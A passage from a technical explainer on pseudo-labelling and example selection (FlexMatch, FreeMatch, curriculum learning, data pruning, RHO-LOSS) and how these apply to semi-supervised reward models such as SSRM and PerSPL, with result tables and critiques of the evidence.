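FlexMatch, the method of Zhang and colleagues, lowers the confidence threshold for classes that the network has not yet learned. For each class, it counts the unlabelled images that the network assigns to that class with more than 0.95 confidence, then divides by the largest such count. The threshold for the class is 0.95 × x/(2 − x), where x is that ratio. If the largest count is 4,000 and the count for "cat" is 2,000, the ratio is 0.5 and the threshold for cats falls to 0.32. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, FlexMatch had an error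 of 39.94%, compared with 46.42% for FixMatch.

The rule treats a class with few confident images as hard, but the class may just be rare. SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, contains some digits more often than others. The thresholds for the rarer digits stayed low even after the network had learned those digits, and kept letting in wrong labels. With 1,000 labels, FlexMatch had an error of 6.72%, against 1.96% for FixMatch.

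FreeMatch ties the threshold to the network's average confidence on unlabelled images. With ten classes, the threshold starts at 0.1, which lets in almost every image, and rises as the network becomes more confident. FreeMatch also lowers the threshold for classes the network predicts less often. The largest gain was on STL-10, where some of the 100,000 unlabelled images show objects from outside the ten classes. With 40 labels, the error was 15.56%, against 29.15% for FlexMatch and 35.97% for FixMatch. Part of that gain may come from an added penalty that encourages varied predictions. When Wang and colleagues compared the threshold rules alone on CIFAR-10, FreeMatch's and FlexMatch's performed practically equally. Both papers also report the lowest error at any point in a run, but a developer would need many labelled test images to identify that point.

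SoftMatch replaces the cut-off with a weight. Every label with at least average confidence counts in full, and below the average the weight falls off along a bell curve:

weight = exp(−(confidence − average)² / (2 × variance))

When confidence averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a label with 0.7 confidence gets a weight of 0.61 and one with 0.6 confidence gets 0.14. On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in a thousand classes, Chen and colleagues report an error of 40.52% with 100,000 labels, against 43.66% for FixMatch. FreeMatch had an error of 40.57% in the same setting, so weighting and a rising threshold did about equally well.

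All three methods rely on the network's confidence. Rizve, Duarte and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling*, add a second test to handle badly calibrated networks. They run the network ten times on each image with dropout left on, and measure how much the probability of the chosen class varies. An average of 0.9 can come from ten predictions close to 0.9, or from several near 1 and a few far lower. Their method keeps a label only if the confidence is at least 0.7 and the standard deviation is at most 0.05.

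With 1,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, the error was 22.60% without any selection, 16.50% with the confidence test alone and 8.14% with the full method. The accuracy of the first pseudo-labels helps explain the difference. Overall, 72% were correct, compared with 77% of those that passed the confidence test and 95% of those that passed both tests. A confidence threshold above 0.7 might have closed some of the gap.

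The full method also uses negative labels. If the network gives "ship" a probability below 0.05, it can learn that the image is not a ship, even when it can't tell whether the image shows a cat or a dog. Without negative labels the error was 9.46%, so most of the improvement came from the other parts of the method.

### Early mistakes

When a network starts with fewer labels, its accuracy depends more on which images are labelled. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with one labelled image for each of the ten classes. Across four random choices of the ten images, with four runs each, accuracy ranged from 49% to 85%. With ten highly typical images, the median was 78%. With ten unusual images, the network never did better than random guessing, although it had the same unlabelled images to learn from.

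Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, studied how such failures develop, using FlexMatch on the two crescents. With 5, 10 or 20 labels per class, the pseudo-labels ended up about equally accurate. With 2 per class they were much worse, and after the first 25 of 200 training steps the network corrected few of its remaining mistakes. The researchers then improved the pseudo-labels for five passes by adding labels from a clustering algorithm, either at the start of training or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Averaged over 20 runs, this helped most at the start.

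That experiment's design somewhat favours early help, because the clustering labels were mostly better than the network's own at the start, and a network that has trained for longer has less to gain from them. The result still fits the mechanism that Arazo and colleagues measured, since an early wrong label has more time to raise the network's certainty.

FreeMatch does well with a threshold that starts low, although a threshold should arguably start strict if early mistakes matter most. The two findings are compatible if the early labels are mostly right, or if the labelled images and strong alterations can correct the wrong ones. On SVHN, however, Wang and colleagues found that a low early threshold impeded learning, so they trained on labelled images first and kept the threshold between 0.9 and 0.95.

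Resetting the network before each round of training is another way to limit the damage. Rizve and colleagues do this, as do Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues (2021). *Curriculum Labeling*, the latter paper, reports 94.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. The new network still learns from the old one's labels, but it doesn't start from the parameters that produced them.

### From images to preference pairs

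Several of these techniques need little adaptation for a reward model. A developer can include a minimum number of human-labelled pairs in every batch, restart from the original language model in each round, and use dropout to check whether a margin is stable. They could also set a separate threshold for each kind of prompt, such as chat or mathematics, instead of each image class. But negative labels add nothing when there are only two options, because ruling out answer B is the same as choosing answer A.

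Repeating the human labels is also riskier for reward models than for image classifiers. *You can't handle the (dirty) truth* (2024) points out that the usual account of pseudo-labelling overlooks the quality of the labelled data. This oversight does little harm with photographs of cats and ships, but preference labels contain many mistakes, and requiring a minimum number of human labels in each batch would repeat those mistakes too.

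Strong alteration is the hardest part to transfer to text. Inverting the colours in a picture of a cat doesn't change its label, but text has no obvious equivalent of that change. Rizve and colleagues note that a rich set of alterations isn't always available for text, speech or video. General-purpose substitutes can be much weaker even on images. When Sohn and colleagues replaced the image distortions with blended pairs of images, the error on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels rose from 5.07% to 10.99%. For text classification they mention back-translation, or translating a text into another language and back.

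Rewording is fairly safe when the label is the topic of a news article, but in a preference pair it can change what the label depends on. Of the six invented pairs in the first section, pair 2 would keep its label, because a reply that breaks off mid-sentence is still incomplete when reworded. In pair 4, a paraphrase could fix the mistake in the proof or introduce a new one, and in pair 6 it could change the length that readers disagree about. So rewording is least reliable on close pairs. Swapping the two answers and reversing the label is always safe, but it helps only a pairwise model, because a scalar model would give the same two scores in either order.

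SoftMatch's tests on text also suggest that the rule for selecting labels matters less when the labels are opinions. On news topics, with 40 labeled examples, the error was 17.10% with FixMatch and 12.68% with SoftMatch. On Amazon reviews, where the task is to predict a rating from one to five stars, the error with 1,000 labeled examples was 42.70% with FixMatch and 42.14% with SoftMatch, a difference within the variation between runs. This evidence is weak because the two tests also used different numbers of labeled examples.

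A pseudo-label for a photograph is right or wrong according to a hidden true label, but a pair on which readers split evenly has no such label. Training on a strongly altered copy of that pair would push the model even harder towards certainty. A calibrated reward model stays near 0.5 on the pair, so a confidence filter rightly drops it. If the model is overconfident, the filter can keep the pair, and the dropout test won't detect the problem if the model is equally overconfident in every run.

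## Training on easy or hard examples first

When a model labels its own data, the examples it is uncertain about also have the least reliable labels. The effect of training on them therefore depends on both how much the model can learn from them and how often their labels are wrong. Experiments outside preference learning isolate the first effect by fixing the labels in advance and varying only which examples are used or their order.

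### Two opposite intuitions

The argument for starting with easy examples comes from teaching. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) defines a curriculum as a sequence of training sets that starts with easy examples and adds harder ones until all are included. Unlike a confidence filter, which may exclude hard examples permanently, a curriculum eventually uses them. The paper suggests that this order wastes less time on examples the model cannot yet learn from, and that early training on a simpler problem may lead to a better final solution.

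In one experiment, a small network learned to sort drawings into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The easy set contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The network did best when it spent the first 128 of up to 256 passes on the easy set before switching to the harder set. A network that trained on both sets together from the start did worse, so the extra drawings in the easy set don't explain the gain. Training on the easy set alone gave poor results.

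Another experiment left out hard examples. The data were points from two overlapping bell curves, and "easy" points were those on the correct side of the ideal boundary. A linear classifier trained on 50 easy points had an error of 16.3%, against 17.1% for one trained on 50 ordinary points. The ideal boundary has an error of 15.9%, so training on easy points removed about two thirds of the avoidable error. But the excluded points were those whose labels contradicted the ideal classifier, so finding them required already knowing that classifier.

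Training on easy examples first requires a way to identify them. Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010), in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, use the model's own loss. Their method trains only on examples whose loss is below a threshold, and raises the threshold by a factor of 1.3 each round until every example is included. They tested it on DNA sequences, predicting whether a gene binds to a given protein. For four of five proteins, the test error was within 0.6 percentage points of ordinary training's. For the fifth, it fell from 35.42% to 30.84%, because ordinary training had got stuck in a bad solution.

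The model in that experiment also had to infer a hidden quantity, the position of a telltale pattern in the sequence. Kumar, Packer and Koller considered calling an example easy when the model had high confidence in its estimate, but chose the loss on the true label instead, partly because "certainty does not imply correctness". They could use this loss because they had the true label for every example.

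The opposite approach, training on hard examples, rests on the intuition that a model learns little from examples it already gets right. This idea became influential in object detection, where a program checks thousands of regions in each image for objects and most regions show only background. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016) describes a method that computes the loss on every region, sorts the regions by loss and trains on those with the highest.

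*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) keeps every region but changes the weights. If the model gives the correct class a probability of p, the loss is

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

where γ is a constant that the developer sets. With γ at 2, the loss on a region with p = 0.9 shrinks to a hundredth of its ordinary value, and the loss on a region with p = 0.5 shrinks only to a quarter. Focal loss scored 3.2 points higher than online hard-example mining on average precision, a detection measure that runs from 0 to 100. So even in a field where mining works, giving easy examples a small weight was better than discarding them.

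### Order alone

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) compared easy-first and hard-first training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *When Do Curricula Work?*. They scored each image's difficulty with the c-score, the share of networks trained without that image that classify it correctly. An image with a c-score of 0.95 is easy, and one with 0.2 is hard.

In each run, Wu and colleagues started training the network on part of the training set and added more images over time. They added the images from easy to hard (curriculum), from hard to easy (anti-curriculum) or in random order. The random order was a control, because a growing training set might help regardless of order. They tried 180 schedules, which varied the set's starting size and how fast it grew.

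"When Do Curricula Work?" found that a curriculum had at most a marginal benefit in a standard training run of 35,200 steps. Adding examples in random order worked as well as adding easy or hard ones first, or better, so the paper attributes any gain to the growing training set. It also found that networks trained without an imposed order learn images in a highly consistent sequence, which may be why an explicit curriculum adds little.

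The results changed when Wu and colleagues shortened the training. On CIFAR-100, training on easy examples first clearly helped with both 1,760 steps (about five passes through the data) and 352 steps (about one pass). Training on hard examples first did not help.

They then replaced between 20% and 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels with random ones. Easy-first order again helped and hard-first order did not, likely because mislabelled images look hard. If a photograph of a ship is labelled "cat", networks that have not trained on it will mostly predict "ship" and give "cat" a score close to zero. Easy-first order leaves such images until late in training, while hard-first order starts with them.

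### Which examples to keep

Data pruning removes examples permanently instead of reordering them. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analyses pruning for the perceptron, a simple classifier that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. In the paper's model, a "teacher" perceptron labels random points. A "probe" perceptron trains briefly on these labels and ranks the points by margin. A new "student" perceptron then trains only on the points with the smallest margins, which are the hardest.

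Which examples to keep depends on the number of training points per parameter. Keeping the hardest beats keeping a random subset when points are plentiful, but does worse when they are scarce, and then keeping the easiest is better than either. Easy points lie far from the teacher's boundary and show roughly where it runs. Hard points lie close to it and determine its exact position, but a student that has only a few of them overfits. Sorscher and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained an image network on pruned subsets of CIFAR-10. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) has since proved both halves of the rule, the "keep hard" half in slightly modified form, for methods that either keep or drop each example.

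In theory, pruning could greatly reduce the amount of training data needed. Doubling a randomly chosen training set only halves the student's error, but the error can fall exponentially with the number of points kept if the ranking is perfect and the pruning gets harsher as the pool grows.

But in practice the probe that ranks the points is imperfect, so the points closest to its boundary may be far from the teacher's boundary and contain less information about it. If the two boundaries differ by 10 degrees, pruning a large pool to less than 24% of its size brings no further gain. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%. In this set-up the probe disagrees with the teacher on a share of points equal to the angle divided by 180 degrees, so the two probes are right 94% and 89% of the time. The limit would be higher still for a less accurate probe.

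The gains on ImageNet were modest. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten ways of scoring difficulty and kept the hardest images under each. Only a few scores allowed them to drop about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. One of these needed no labels. It grouped similar images into clusters and treated an image as hard if it was far from its cluster's centre. Pruning with any of the scores made the classes more unequal in size, which reduced accuracy until the researchers partly rebalanced them. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods based on difficulty scores generally fail under harsher pruning, when they keep 30% of the data or less.

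If a model has already trained on other data, you can prune much more of its new training data without hurting performance. Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned a network on CIFAR-10 after it had trained on a larger version of ImageNet. It did as well or better with only 10% of the CIFAR-10 images as with all of them. Reward models also start from a trained language model, so a small set of well-chosen pairs might be enough if the labels are right.

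### Subtracting the loss that training can't remove

To separate unlearned examples from mislabelled ones, Mindermann and colleagues use the held-out model mentioned in the first section. Their method, RHO-LOSS, scores each example by a subtraction:

score = loss under the model in training − loss under the held-out model

The second term estimates how much loss would remain after training on other data of the same kind. At each step, the method draws ten times as many examples as it needs and trains on the highest-scoring tenth.

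For example, the model in training might give the label "cat" a probability of 0.1 on two photographs with that label. The loss on both is 2.30, so mining by loss treats them the same. The first shows a cat from an unusual angle. The held-out model has trained on similar photographs and gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, for a loss of 0.36. The second is a mislabelled photograph of a ship, and the held-out model gives "cat" a probability of only 0.02, for a loss of 3.91.

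| Photograph labelled "cat" | Loss, model in training | Loss, held-out model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cat from an unusual angle | 2.30 | 0.36 | 1.94 |
| A mislabelled ship | 2.30 | 3.91 | −1.61 |

RHO-LOSS would select the cat and skip the ship. It would also skip an ordinary cat that the model has already learned, because its loss on that image is close to zero and the score can't be much higher than the loss. Outliers also tend to score low, because the held-out data contain few examples like them.

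Mindermann and colleagues compared this rule with several others, including random selection. "Highest loss" is hard-example mining based on loss. "Most uncertain" selects a subset once, before training, using another network's uncertainty. "Easiest for held-out model" uses only the second term of the formula, so it selects examples that the held-out model predicts well. The table gives final accuracy in per cent. For the rows with label noise, the researchers randomly changed 10% of the labels.

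| Data | Highest loss | Most uncertain | Easiest for held-out model | Random | RHO-LOSS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, label noise | 28 | 48 | 62 | 85 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42 | 18 | 43 | 54 | 61 |
| CIFAR-100, label noise | 4 | 14 | 43 | 50 | 60 |
| Clothing-1M | 65 | 55 | 48 | 70 | 72 |

On CIFAR-10, mining by loss beat random selection when the labels were clean. When one label in ten was wrong, mining's accuracy fell from 90% to 28%, while random selection lost only two points. On CIFAR-100, mining did much worse than random selection even with clean labels. Mindermann and colleagues found that mining by loss also favours examples from rare classes, which matter less at test time.

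Always choosing easy examples also led to low accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 60% with clean labels and 62% with noisy ones. The rule was therefore robust to noise, but the network learned too little. Unlike a curriculum, the rule never moved on to harder images.

On Clothing-1M, a set of over a million clothing photographs from the web with many naturally occurring label errors, RHO-LOSS took two passes to match the best accuracy that random selection reached in 50. The held-out model doesn't have to be very accurate, since it was right only 62% of the time on Clothing-1M. On CIFAR-10, a held-out network with 1/21 as many parameters sped up training at least as much as a full-sized one.

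These speed-ups may not carry over to language models. *No Train No Gain* (2023) tested RHO-LOSS in language-model pretraining. With a fixed computing budget, RHO-LOSS had no advantage over ordinary training that fully decayed the learning rate.

### Tests on language models

More recent experiments on language models mostly support the finding that order matters little when training is long enough. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, which they ranked by five measures of difficulty, including the model's confidence margin. Whether easy-first or hard-first order worked better depended on the model's ability and the task's complexity.

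*Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) trained language models to write code for neural networks. Random order matched or beat the curriculum at three of five stages, but the comparison used only one random order. *Statistical Properties of the King Wen Sequence* (2026) reports a test on a very small model in which random order did best, with hard-first and easy-first order close behind and nearly tied.

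*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three curricula based on linguistic difficulty. The curricula made late training more stable in smaller models, but the difference narrowed as model size increased. Sorting by difficulty also changed when each source of text, such as web pages or code, appeared in training, so the effect may not come from difficulty itself.

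The most striking gain is in *ZGCM-1* (2026), which compares two runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with random data order and one with a curriculum. On code, the random-order run scored 1.99 bits per byte and the curriculum run scored 0.81, where lower means the model predicts text better. But the developers sorted only ordinary prose by difficulty and shuffled the code, so putting easy code first can't explain the improvement. The curriculum run did slightly worse on three general benchmarks, which are closer to the sorted prose than code is. The developers also removed garbled documents from the curriculum run's data but not from the other run's.

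*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) gives better evidence that order matters. The researchers took three curriculum runs, shuffled the data each had used up to its best point, and trained again. Training on the shuffled subset beat training on the full data in random order, which suggests that leaving out the hardest text helped. Keeping the subset in its original easy-first order did better still. The comparison somewhat favours the curriculum, because the researchers chose runs that had peaked early and cut the data at the peak.

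Gains also appear when training data are limited. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) ordered examples by their estimated effect on the model's predictions. The best results among several variants were 12.42 percentage points above random order with one type of model and 4.62 with another. Together with the stability effect in small models, these gains fit Wu and colleagues' finding that order matters most when resources are limited.

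The pruning results have a parallel in language models. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) cites two projects, LIMO and s1, in which a small set of difficult, carefully chosen mathematics problems raised a model's average score on AIME, an American school competition. On the hardest AIME questions, however, more data helped. The score rose from 28.4 with 1,000 examples to 35.4 with 2,000 and 52.1 with 10,000. The paper's explanation, which resembles that of Sorscher and colleagues, is that a few hard examples help most when a model is already strong at a task, while a weaker model needs more data. The earlier experiments that produced these figures were not designed to test this theory, so they illustrate it more than they confirm it.

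### When the labels are the model's own

All of these results depend on label errors being unrelated to the model being trained. The perceptron theory assumes perfect labels, and the noise experiments changed labels at random. Pseudo-labels are wrong most often on the uncertain pairs that hard-example mining selects. In the first section's example of six invented pairs, the expected error rate on such pairs was 41%. Random noise at a quarter of that rate ruined mining by loss on CIFAR-10, but the comparison is loose because those wrong labels had a much higher loss than a pseudo-label can have.

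Suppose the probe in the perceptron set-up labels the points as well as ranking them. Every label then agrees with the probe's boundary, so a student with enough points learns to copy the probe, including its mistakes. Keeping the points nearest that boundary only makes the copy more exact. The advice to keep hard examples when data are plentiful therefore does not justify mining pseudo-labels, even though a developer can generate as many unlabelled pairs as needed.

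Self-paced learning also works differently when the model labels its own data. A loss below 0.22 is then the same as a confidence above 0.8, so the method becomes a confidence filter with a threshold that falls over time. With outside labels, an example has a high loss and enters training late if the model confidently predicts a different label. A pseudo-label always matches the model's prediction, so the model's confident mistakes enter first.

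RHO-LOSS could still help if the held-out model learned from outside labels. Suppose a reward model prefers the worse answer in a close pair with 0.55 confidence, so the loss on its pseudo-label is 0.60. If a held-out model gives that answer a probability of 0.3, its loss is 1.20. Subtracting this from the reward model's loss gives a score of −0.60, and the pair is dropped. But if the held-out model has learned the same mistake and gives that answer 0.7, the score is +0.24, which favors training on the wrong label. A developer could make shared mistakes less likely by splitting the human labels between the two models, but this would weaken the seed model.

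## Keeping only confident labels: SSRM and PerSPL

An early test of confidence filtering on preference data used simulated robots. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) trained a reward model to compare two short clips of a robot's behaviour. A program that knew the true reward replaced the human judge and labelled the pairs on which three copies of the reward model disagreed most. The reward model labelled other, randomly drawn pairs, and only labels with a confidence above 0.99, or 0.999 on some tasks, were used for training. *SURF* also trained the model on slightly shifted and shortened clips, a mild counterpart of the altered images in FixMatch. On a task where a robot arm opens a window, 400 of the program's labels were enough to match training on the true reward, while the same method without pseudo-labels or altered clips needed 2,500. Of four thresholds between 0.95 and 0.999,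 the lowest did worst, but *SURF* did not test training without a threshold.

### How SSRM works

Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling (SSRM), by He and colleagues, applies a confidence filter to language-model answers, using the self-training loop set out in the first section. The main reward models are pairwise and predict the letter, A or B, of the better answer. The model's confidence is the probability of that letter, and the threshold for keeping a label is 0.8. The researchers shuffle the order of the answers so that the model doesn't learn to prefer a position.

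He and colleagues tested three models. Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B are general chat models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. For these two, the researchers took about 700,000 labelled pairs from eight public datasets and hid most of the labels. Gemma's seed model trained on a quarter of the labels (175,000) and Llama's on a sixteenth (43,750). The third model, PairRM, has only 0.4 billion parameters, but its developers had already trained it to compare answers. It received no new outside labels, only a separate pool of 990,000 unlabelled pairs.

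Each round makes a single pass through the data. In the paper's pseudocode, each round continues from the previous model, but according to the appendix, each round restarts from the original checkpoint because repeated passes tend to cause overfitting. In the second section, a label with a confidence of 0.8 or more could push the margin with a force of at most 0.2. That limit applies only to the model that assigned the label, so restarting can remove it. A fresh copy of Gemma or Llama scores near chance on RewardBench, so it will often disagree with the label, and the update is then much larger. PairRM's original checkpoint is also its seed model, so in the first round it trains only on labels it already agrees with.

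### Results by round

The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench in per cent. The last column is for a model trained on the true labels of all 700,000 pairs.

| | Seed model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B | 52.4 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.8 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| PairRM | 58.0 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | – |

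Self-training closed 76% of the gap between the seed model and the fully labelled one for Gemma, and 88% for Llama. Llama scored 83.7 when He and colleagues trained it on a quarter of the labels without self-training, and 84.2 when they started with a sixteenth of the labels and ran three rounds of self-training. The pseudo-labels therefore replaced roughly 130,000 outside labels. They would probably have replaced fewer with a better seed model. He and colleagues gave Llama fewer labels than Gemma because training it on a quarter of them left little room for improvement.

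Some categories had large swings that don't show up in the averages. Gemma's accuracy on Reasoning fell from 51.6% to 41.4% in the first round and rose to 68.1% in the second. The paper reports no repeated runs, so it's hard to know how much of this is chance.

He and colleagues also report the number of pairs in each training set, so we can work out how much of the unlabelled pool passed the filter.

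| | Pseudo-labels kept, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | Share of the pool | Share of the training set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B | 135,000 / 231,000 / 228,000 | 26% / 44% / 43% | 44% / 57% / 57% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51,000 / 247,000 / 308,000 | 8% / 38% / 47% | 54% / 85% / 88% |
| PairRM | 153,000 / 198,000 / 281,000 | 15% / 20% / 28% | 100% / 100% / 100% |

Llama's largest gain, ten points, came from the most confident 8% of its pool. In every case, more than half of the pool was still unused in the last round.

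Progress slowed after the first or second round. He and colleagues suggest that Gemma had reached the limit of its capacity, but the same model scored three points higher when trained on all the true labels, so capacity can't be the whole reason. The table shows that Gemma kept almost the same number of pseudo-labels in round 3 as in round 2. This suggests a simpler explanation, since a fresh copy trained on nearly the same amount of similar data should score about the same.

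With one round of self-training, Gemma's score still rose steadily as the share of data with outside labels grew from a sixteenth, and with half the data labelled it nearly matched the score of the fully labelled model.

RewardBench is an imperfect guide to how useful a reward model is. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. He and colleagues ran one test of usefulness. They had Gemma's seed model and its round-3 model label the same pairs, then trained an unaligned Gemma-2B on each set of labels with DPO. GPT-4 graded the resulting models' answers to the chat questions in MT-Bench on a scale from 1 to 10. The unaligned model scored 1.41, the one trained on the seed model's labels 1.76, and the one trained on the round-3 labels 2.29. The order agrees with RewardBench, although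 all three models are very weak.

### Confidence and calibration

To check calibration, He and colleagues plotted Gemma's predicted probabilities against how often the predictions were right. The seed model was underconfident, especially between 0.2 and 0.8, meaning its preferences were right more often than its probabilities suggested. After three rounds, the curve lay much closer to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration. The probabilities that the model gave to the truly better answer in each pair were mostly near 0.5 at first and noticeably higher after three rounds.

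They credit the confidence filter for the improvement, particularly at high confidence. But part of it has a more mechanical explanation, because training on its own labels tends to raise a model's confidence even without a filter, as the second section showed, and this corrects a model that is underconfident. Gemma's accuracy also rose, so the added confidence had some basis, but the result doesn't show that a seed model that starts out overconfident would improve too.

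Underconfidence also made the filter stricter than it needed to be. The filter discarded many labels with confidence just below 0.8 that were more reliable than their confidence implied.

### The decline on Chat Hard

The method looks weakest on Chat Hard, the RewardBench category with trick questions and superficially good answers. The first column shows the chat models before any preference training, and guessing would score 50%.

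| Accuracy on Chat Hard (%) | Untrained | Seed model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B | 50.0 | 36.0 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 35.7 | 37.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3 | 40.8 | 52.9 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| PairRM | – | 53.3 | 43.2 | 38.4 | 43.0 | – |

PairRM's accuracy fell ten points over three rounds, which is 47 of the category's 456 pairs and too many to attribute to chance. Gemma stayed far below the accuracy of random guessing throughout. Llama also started below that level but rose well above it.

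He and colleagues attribute the decline to length. They say that Chat favours longer answers and Chat Hard shorter ones, so improving on one lowers accuracy on the other, and that small models lack the capacity to do well on both.

Reward models tend to favour long answers. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), one of the two papers He and colleagues cite for this account, measured the correlation between score and length for answers to the same prompt. The correlation averaged 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, a public reward model, and 0.06 for the paper's own model, built on Llama-3-8B. The paper's model, which had the weaker length bias, was also more accurate on Chat Hard (65.1% against 58.6%), but the two models also differ in their base models and training data.

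The scores don't fit a trade-off well. PairRM lost 47 pairs on Chat Hard and gained about five on Chat, and between the first and second rounds it got worse on both. Gemma improved on both in the first round. Lambert and colleagues also write that they designed RewardBench so that the chosen answer is about as long as the rejected one or shorter. They built one Chat subset from two models whose answers average 1,790 and 1,774 characters, so length can't separate good answers from bad ones there. It may do so in other parts of Chat, which pair a strong model with a much weaker one.

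The pairs in Chat Hard suggest a broader bias than length. Of the 456 pairs, 319 were designed to fool the judge, most often by taking the rejected answer from a similar but different instruction. The other 137 are ordinary comparisons. Starling-RM-7B, a public reward model, was right on about 80% of the ordinary pairs but on only 31% and 24% of the two largest adversarial groups. A model that prefers polished answers and ignores whether they fit the question would produce this pattern. Length may be part of what makes an answer look polished, but He and colleagues didn't measure how their models' preferences varied with length.

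The systematic error described in the second section, where confidently wrong labels pass the filter, can't explain Gemma's low score. The score fell from 50% to 36% while the seed model was training on outside labels, and pseudo-labels didn't fix the problem. True labels should have prevented such an error, but the model trained with all of them scored 37.5%, hardly better than the self-trained one.

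Llama's seed model had nearly the same fault, and self-training removed it, so a seed model that scores below chance on some kind of pair doesn't always pass the fault on. The filter may have removed the seed model's mistakes because its confidence in them was low, or the confident pairs may have included enough correct examples of a similar kind to outweigh the mistakes.

PairRM fits the account of systematic error best, because it trained only on its own labels, and in the first round all of them matched its existing preferences. Yet that round raised its accuracy on Safety from 39.8% to 84.1%, reversing a preference that was mostly wrong. He and colleagues suggest that the pool made up for a lack of safety data in PairRM's original training, but the pool contributed only prompts and answers, and PairRM produced every label. A small shift in how highly PairRM ranks refusals could change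 the Safety score a lot, because refusing is the right choice in about two thirds of the Safety pairs.

Because He and colleagues had the hidden labels for the whole pool, they could have tested the systematic-error account directly for Gemma and Llama by checking how accurate the confident pseudo-labels were for each kind of prompt. However, they report calibration only for the data as a whole. Without that breakdown, the causes most likely differ: the training data or the size of the model for Gemma, and mainly its own labels for PairRM.

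Other evidence shows that better outside labels can help a great deal on Chat Hard. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on two datasets of rated answers. It scored 59.7% with HelpSteer, one of the eight datasets that He and colleagues used, and 80.3% with the newer HelpSteer2. HelpSteer had one annotator per answer and HelpSteer2 had at least three, and the correlation between helpfulness and length fell from 0.20 to 0.08. The newer answers also came from stronger models, so annotation wasn't the only difference.

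### The missing comparison

He and colleagues chose the 0.8 threshold to make the process reliable. The paper and its appendix report no results for other thresholds, for training on every pseudo-label, or for training on the uncertain ones. They considered an unfiltered run pointless, for the mistaken reason discussed in the second section. So their experiments show that self-training with a filter can improve a reward model, but not how much the filter contributes.

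The comparison would have been easy to run. In Llama's first round, for instance, SSRM could have replaced the 51,000 confident pairs with 51,000 random ones labelled by the same seed model. That would have kept the training set the same size, which matters because each round of SSRM adds training steps as well as pseudo-labels. SSRM also uses the same threshold in every round, whereas Self-Evolved Reward Learning, covered in the next section, changes which pairs it selects as the model improves.

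### One answer, many users

SSRM is meant to find the answer that people in general prefer. A pair like number 6 in the first section has no such answer, because half of the readers want detail and half want brevity, but each reader still has a preference. *PerSPL* (Personalized Semi-supervised Preference Learning; Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses self-training to learn these personal preferences.

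The labelled data are between 9 and 150 comparisons from each user, depending on the test. The unlabelled data are a shared pool of single answers, each with its prompt but no alternative answer. The method labels an answer "good" or "bad" separately for each user, so the same long explanation can be labelled good for one person and bad for another.

Xu and colleagues use an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, which stays fixed, to turn each answer into a list of 4,096 numbers. They train only a small layer that converts those numbers into a few basic scores, and a set of weights for each user that determine how much each score counts.

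### Why scores don't compare across prompts

A single answer has no margin, so the method has to label it good or bad by comparing its score with a fixed cut-off, which has to mean the same thing for every prompt. Ordinary reward-model training doesn't ensure that, because the loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Wang and colleagues had already pointed this out in *HelpSteer2*, and their reward model avoids the problem by predicting annotators' ratings on a scale from 0 to 4.

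Xu and colleagues give an example with two prompts. On the first, the chosen answer scores 101 and the rejected one 100. On the second, the scores are 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, by the same margin. But the rejected answer to the first prompt scores far higher than the chosen answer to the second, so if we compare each chosen answer with each rejected one, the model gets only three of the four comparisons right.

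SSRM and SURF don't have this problem because they label pairs. Any amount that a prompt adds to both responses' scores cancels in the margin, so one margin threshold can work for all prompts.

### Centring and calibrating

PerSPL's remedy is to keep the average of each labelled pair's scores close to zero. It adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = 0.01 × average of ((score of chosen + score of rejected) / 2)²

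In the example, full centring turns both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5. The margins are still 1, and all four comparisons are now correct. Their average logistic loss falls from 24.9 to 0.31, and nearly all of the drop comes from the one comparison that was wrong before. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that the loss on comparisons across prompts exceeds the ordinary pairwise loss by at most a quarter of the variance of the pair averages.

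With the penalty in place, the method works in rounds:

1. Train the small layer and the user weights on the labelled comparisons.
2. For each user, fit a calibrator, a curve that converts a score into the probability that an answer with this score is one the user would choose. The curve may rise or stay level as the score increases, but it can't fall.
3. Score the pool for each user. If the probability is above a threshold such as 0.8, label the answer "good". If it is below 0.2, label it "bad". Otherwise leave the answer out.
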